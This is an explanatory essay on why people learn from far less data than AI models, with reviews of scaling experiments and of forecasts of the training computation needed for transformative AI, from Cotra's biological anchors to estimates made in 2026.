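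Extra computation on the same data can provide some of the benefit of a larger network. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model matched the loss they had predicted for a single model of infinite size.

These experiments can't rule out Gwern's proposal. The brain has over 5,000 times as many synapses as even Q Labs' ensemble had parameters, and a gain on rare, difficult problems might hardly change the average loss. But the proposal is right only if increasing size starts to help again far beyond the point where the measured benefit levels off.

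### Inherited knowledge, replay and planning

People may also need less data because they inherit some of what they need through evolution, though the size of the genome limits how much. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while leading AI models take up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than that, since 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the space needed to store one bit per synapse. The genome therefore can't contain a trained brain, but it could contain a good learning method and useful goals, as Patel thinks it does.

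A little inherited structure can help. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of non-language patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster in normal training and reached up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. These gains are small compared with the factor of thousands that needs explaining.

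Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on what they already know when they play a new video game. They removed familiar cues from the game, for example by replacing recognizable objects with plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. In a smaller related game, removing most of these cues hardly affected an AI agent, which had started without such knowledge. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the human advantage in games like this, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge people inherited and how much they learned as children.

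Patel also objects that a head start should no longer matter once a model has trained on trillions of tokens. Models trained on that much data still need large amounts of expert data to learn new skills, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But a trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt, so the size of the remaining gap depends on the task.

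The brain also gets more from each experience by replaying memories and imagining what might happen next. AI systems can do something similar by learning a model of their environment and using it to plan. One such system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. On *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find, it scored 100, compared with a human score of about 70,000. Replay and planning can save a lot of data, but in these games they didn't replace a person's sense of what was worth trying.

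Steven Byrnes thinks the whole comparison with very large language models is wrong. He accepts that the brain's size could in principle explain its data efficiency, but he points out that brains keep learning throughout life, plan using a model of the world and don't learn by pure imitation as language models do. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. For example, he says no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading.

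Nobody has run that test with a network as large as the brain, so size could still be part of the reason. But in the text experiments, single networks gained little from growing beyond about a billion parameters, while repetition, stronger weight decay and ensembles all helped. That fits Byrnes's view that the learning method matters more than the number of synapses, although it doesn't show that the brain uses the method he has in mind.

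## What have forecasters concluded about the computation and data AI needs?

Some forecasters take the brain's size as a guide to how large AI must become, which suggests that it will need enormous amounts of data and computation. Others take the brain's short training, a single human lifetime, as proof that far less is enough. Such comparisons predate scaling laws. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces them to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010.

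### Brain size as a guide to data

The best-known forecast based on brain size comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Her main argument has three premises:

1. Transformative AI will need roughly the computing power of a brain.
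2. It will have as many parameters as existing kinds of network would have at that power.
3. A scaling law gives the amount of data needed to train that many parameters.

She concluded that training would take at least 10^31 FLOP, and perhaps millions of times more.

Cotra estimated that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that an AI system would need ten times as much, because she thought the designs of 2020 were less sophisticated. At about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, that gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. This number comes from computing speed rather than a count of synapses, but it falls within her range for synapses, 10^14 to 10^15. For data, she relied largely on Kaplan and colleagues and assumed that the number of data points needed grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives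 the report's median as 22 trillion data points.

A data point in this method can be much longer than a token. It lasts as long as a model has to run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That is about a second for predicting text, but it could be years for writing a novel. The cost of training is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

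At 32 seconds per data point, this comes to 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to Cotra's median for short tasks. She also considered longer tasks, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists the weight she gave to each.

| Task length | Median length | Median training computation | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
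| Long | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 20% |

Cotra gave longer tasks most of the weight because people learn from so little data. She thought transformative AI would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and no existing training method came close. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, trained on 7,000 years of play, and GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She guessed that developers would have to train a model to be a good learner by making it master one unfamiliar skill after another. Each data point would then last as long as it takes to learn a skill.

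The multiplication by task length is the easiest part of this to doubt. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that task length is a poor basis for forecasting because it is so hard to measure that even world-class teams have probably got many of the relevant exponents wrong. Cotra gave it less importance in her 2022 update because she had come to think that AI could transform the world by automating AI research, which mostly needs skill at coding. She thought models could learn to code from short tasks and plentiful code, and that human-like learning could come later. Partly for this reason, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

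Daniel Dewey used a similar method in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), but aimed for an upper bound. He asked how large a model would need to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. He started from estimates that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, and arrived at between 2 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^16 parameters. He then used Kaplan's law to estimate that training would take between 10^12 and 10^26 data points. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how the law applies to different tasks, since the parameter counts vary by a factor of only 10,000. The range is too wide to rule out much, and Dewey later noted that he hadn't taken the Chinchilla results into account.

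### A goal derived backwards

In a 2021 exchange with Kokotajlo, Nostalgebraist raised the more basic objection that Cotra's method doesn't define what the AI has to be able to do. The method fixes the number of parameters, then finds the amount of data that would make that many parameters worthwhile. The goal is therefore whatever performance a network of that size can reach and a smaller one can't.

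Kokotajlo replied that the brain supplies the missing goal. He argued that if it has about 10^15 parameters, it is probably doing important things that a much smaller network couldn't. If transformative AI needs to do any of them, it needs a similar size. But he still had to explain why the brain seems to get too little data for its size. Either a lifetime contains about 10^15 data points after all, or the genome makes up for the missing data, or the scaling law doesn't hold for brains.

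If the law doesn't hold for brains, their size is weak evidence of how large an artificial network has to be. Kokotajlo has become less enthusiastic about the comparison. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion with Cotra and the forecaster Ege Erdil, he put the computation needed a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate.

The Chinchilla law pushed Cotra's forecast later, even though developers can use it to get a lower loss from the same computation, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. This odd result occurs because Cotra's method holds the number of parameters, N, fixed, so replacing N^0.8 with N increased the data required. With a fixed target loss, the same discovery would have made the forecast earlier.

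### Sparse models and the runs of 2026

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, estimated the data and computation needed to train a brain-sized sparse model that uses only one in 32 of its parameters for each token. He assumed the brain has 200 to 300 trillion synapses and gave the model 250 trillion parameters, about 8 trillion of them active. For data, he started from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its dense Llama 3 model. He multiplied this by 6 for sparsity and by 1.5 for the larger scale, which makes about 350 tokens per active parameter, or 2,700 trillion tokens in all. He estimated the computation at 2 × 10^29 FLOP (6 × active parameters × tokens gives 1.3 × 10^29).

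There isn't enough natural text for this, even with many repetitions. Nesov reasoned that the brain must overcome the same shortage by generating a lot of training data from a little, since people born blind become as intelligent as anyone else. That conclusion follows only if a brain needs as much data as a sparse transformer of its size, which is the point in question.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), gives a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, which would put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Patel's figures for leading models, 5 trillion parameters and perhaps 100 trillion tokens, would give 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a dense model and less for a sparse one. By the lower of these rough estimates, Nesov's model would take about 300 times as much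 computation as the largest current runs, and a dense network with 10^14 parameters would take nearly 2,000 times as much (1.2 × 10^30 FLOP).

Cotra's figures assume the training methods of 2020, so they need a further adjustment. According to Astral Codex Ten, better methods have since cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would therefore match a run of around 5 × 10^29 FLOP using 2020 methods, which is a twentieth of Cotra's figure for short tasks.

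She had expected methods to improve by only about 30% a year. Alexander blames this assumption, more than her comparison with the brain, for a forecast that now looks some twenty years too late. Computation and methods together have improved about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error in the computation required moves the forecast date by only three years. Some newer forecasts leave out brain size. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model originally estimated the computation needed for an automated programmer from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete.

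### A lifetime of computation

In his comments on Cotra's update, Cannell estimated the brain's training computation over a human lifetime. He supposed that a brain performs 10^14 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^23 FLOP over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The Chinchilla figure for a dense network with 10^14 parameters is about ten million times higher. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, human-level AI would need no more computation than GPT-3 did.

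The factor of ten million mostly reflects the same shortage of data. At 10^14 FLOP per second, each of the brain's 10^14 synapses performs about one operation a second, so Cannell's total is synapses × seconds. The Chinchilla total is 6 × parameters × tokens. The synapse and parameter counts are both 10^14, so they cancel when the Chinchilla total is divided by Cannell's. This leaves 6 × 2 × 10^15 tokens divided by 10^9 seconds, or 12 million. The size of this gap, like the shortage of data, therefore depends on treating a second of life as comparable to a token.

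Cannell's total still indicates what is physically possible. Even at 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of the range Dewey used, a brain would perform only 10^26 FLOP in its first 32 years, about 12,000 times less than the Chinchilla figure. The brain therefore reaches human ability with far less computation than the scaling law prescribes for a network of its size, although it starts with whatever evolution has provided.

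The argument doesn't explain how to build such a system. Cotra considered her own lifetime estimate, 10^24 FLOP, but doubted it was the right guide. Even assuming it was, she put the median requirement at 10^27 FLOP, then raised it to 10^28 after ruling out some of the lowest values. GPT-3 had already used three times Cannell's figure, and he thought it matched a tenth of a human brain at best. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use several thousand times his figure. By the estimates above, the largest runs passed Cotra's 10^28, in 2020 terms, around 2024, but no system has yet sped up economic growth tenfold.

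### What the human advantage implies

By 2023 Hinton was no longer sure that people learned better than AI. He said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. He made the same argument to the journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces.

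The model has also read far more than a person, which weakens this inference. A person's 200 million words carry about 10^9 bits, at 4 bits per token. At 1 bit per synapse, the brain could store 100,000 times that much. People know fewer facts than a chatbot largely because they don't live long enough to read as many, and this would be true however good their learning algorithm was.

Hinton made a better argument in a panel discussion later that year, published by CBMM (2023), an MIT research centre. Researchers used to compare what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from a little data. He said the gap on a new task is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model that has already been trained. This comparison is fairer for tasks that a model can learn from a few examples in its prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model's earlier training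 took so much more text than the undergraduate's.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses an algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that with it, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. He bases this mainly on his view of how much useful computation the brain does, and only partly on its data efficiency. His estimate works only if that amount is small. A card that performs 10^14 FLOP per second would need 32 years to reach Cannell's total. Storing 10^14 synapses at 4 bits each would also take 50 terabytes, more than a thousand times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes would answer that much of the brain's detail does no useful work, but nobody has an algorithm that shows how much of it can be left out.

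Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that human-level AI is a long way off, because nobody knows how to supply it. A missing algorithm is consistent with both forecasts, since it could be found next year or in fifty years, and the size of the human advantage doesn't indicate when.

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the 2026 LessWrong essay on data efficiency, disputes the premise Byrnes and Bouchard share. He argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known methods could close most of what remains. These methods usually save data by using more computation on each example to plan, replay old experience or generate new text. He therefore expects training human-level AI to take at least 1,000 times the computation the best consumer card can provide, so governments could still limit it by controlling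 large stocks of computing hardware. He is less confident that they could control the use of a trained model, which may be small enough to run on one card.

Knoche's conclusion depends on future methods involving the same trade-offs as present ones. But one of his own examples, Lee and colleagues' training on grid patterns, saved both data and computation. Knoche expects such easy gains to run out, but he is guessing about methods nobody has found yet.

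In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that data has driven most of the recent progress. As evidence, he cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He says rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy its hidden training tricks that way. Published research and staff who change employers could also explain the short lag. Better data could account for part of the threefold yearly gain credited to better methods, so that gain doesn't necessarily contradict Patel.

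He also argues that poor data efficiency needn't stop AI from automating common work. A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over billions of uses, so extremely wasteful training can still be profitable. A human programmer who first had to read every public repository on GitHub would never be worth hiring, because one person's work couldn't recover the cost of that training.

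### The forecasts in late 2026

Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and Knoche considers an estimate of 10 trillion plausible for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Both figures are guesses from outside the companies. If they are roughly right, these models have one-twentieth to one-tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Yet AI has proved open conjectures in mathematics, and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

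This is evidence against the idea that advanced intellectual work needs a network as large as the brain. One commenter on Cotra's update had argued in 2022 that a smaller network might be enough, because a developer can get more data far more easily than an animal can.

It also weakens the case for multiplying by task length. Models now finish tasks as long as those in Cotra's medium category, although even in 2020 terms the largest runs use about 60,000 times less computation than she assigned to it. The comparison is loose because her figure was for transformative AI, not for a single day-long task.

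Patel's claim about inefficient learners has held up well, and the mathematical results go beyond the common work he had in mind. But mathematics suits current training unusually well, because a computer can check proofs, which lets a model practise on huge numbers of problems. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model could learn a job as a new employee must, from only a few weeks of examples and occasional corrections.

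In 2022, Cotra said she would accept that ordinary training had become as data-efficient as a person if a model did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a human encounters in a lifetime. Q Labs' tenfold saving is the best result so far with about that much text, but it is still far from meeting her condition. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm also remains possible, since the success of one method doesn't rule out a much better one. According to Patel, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data.
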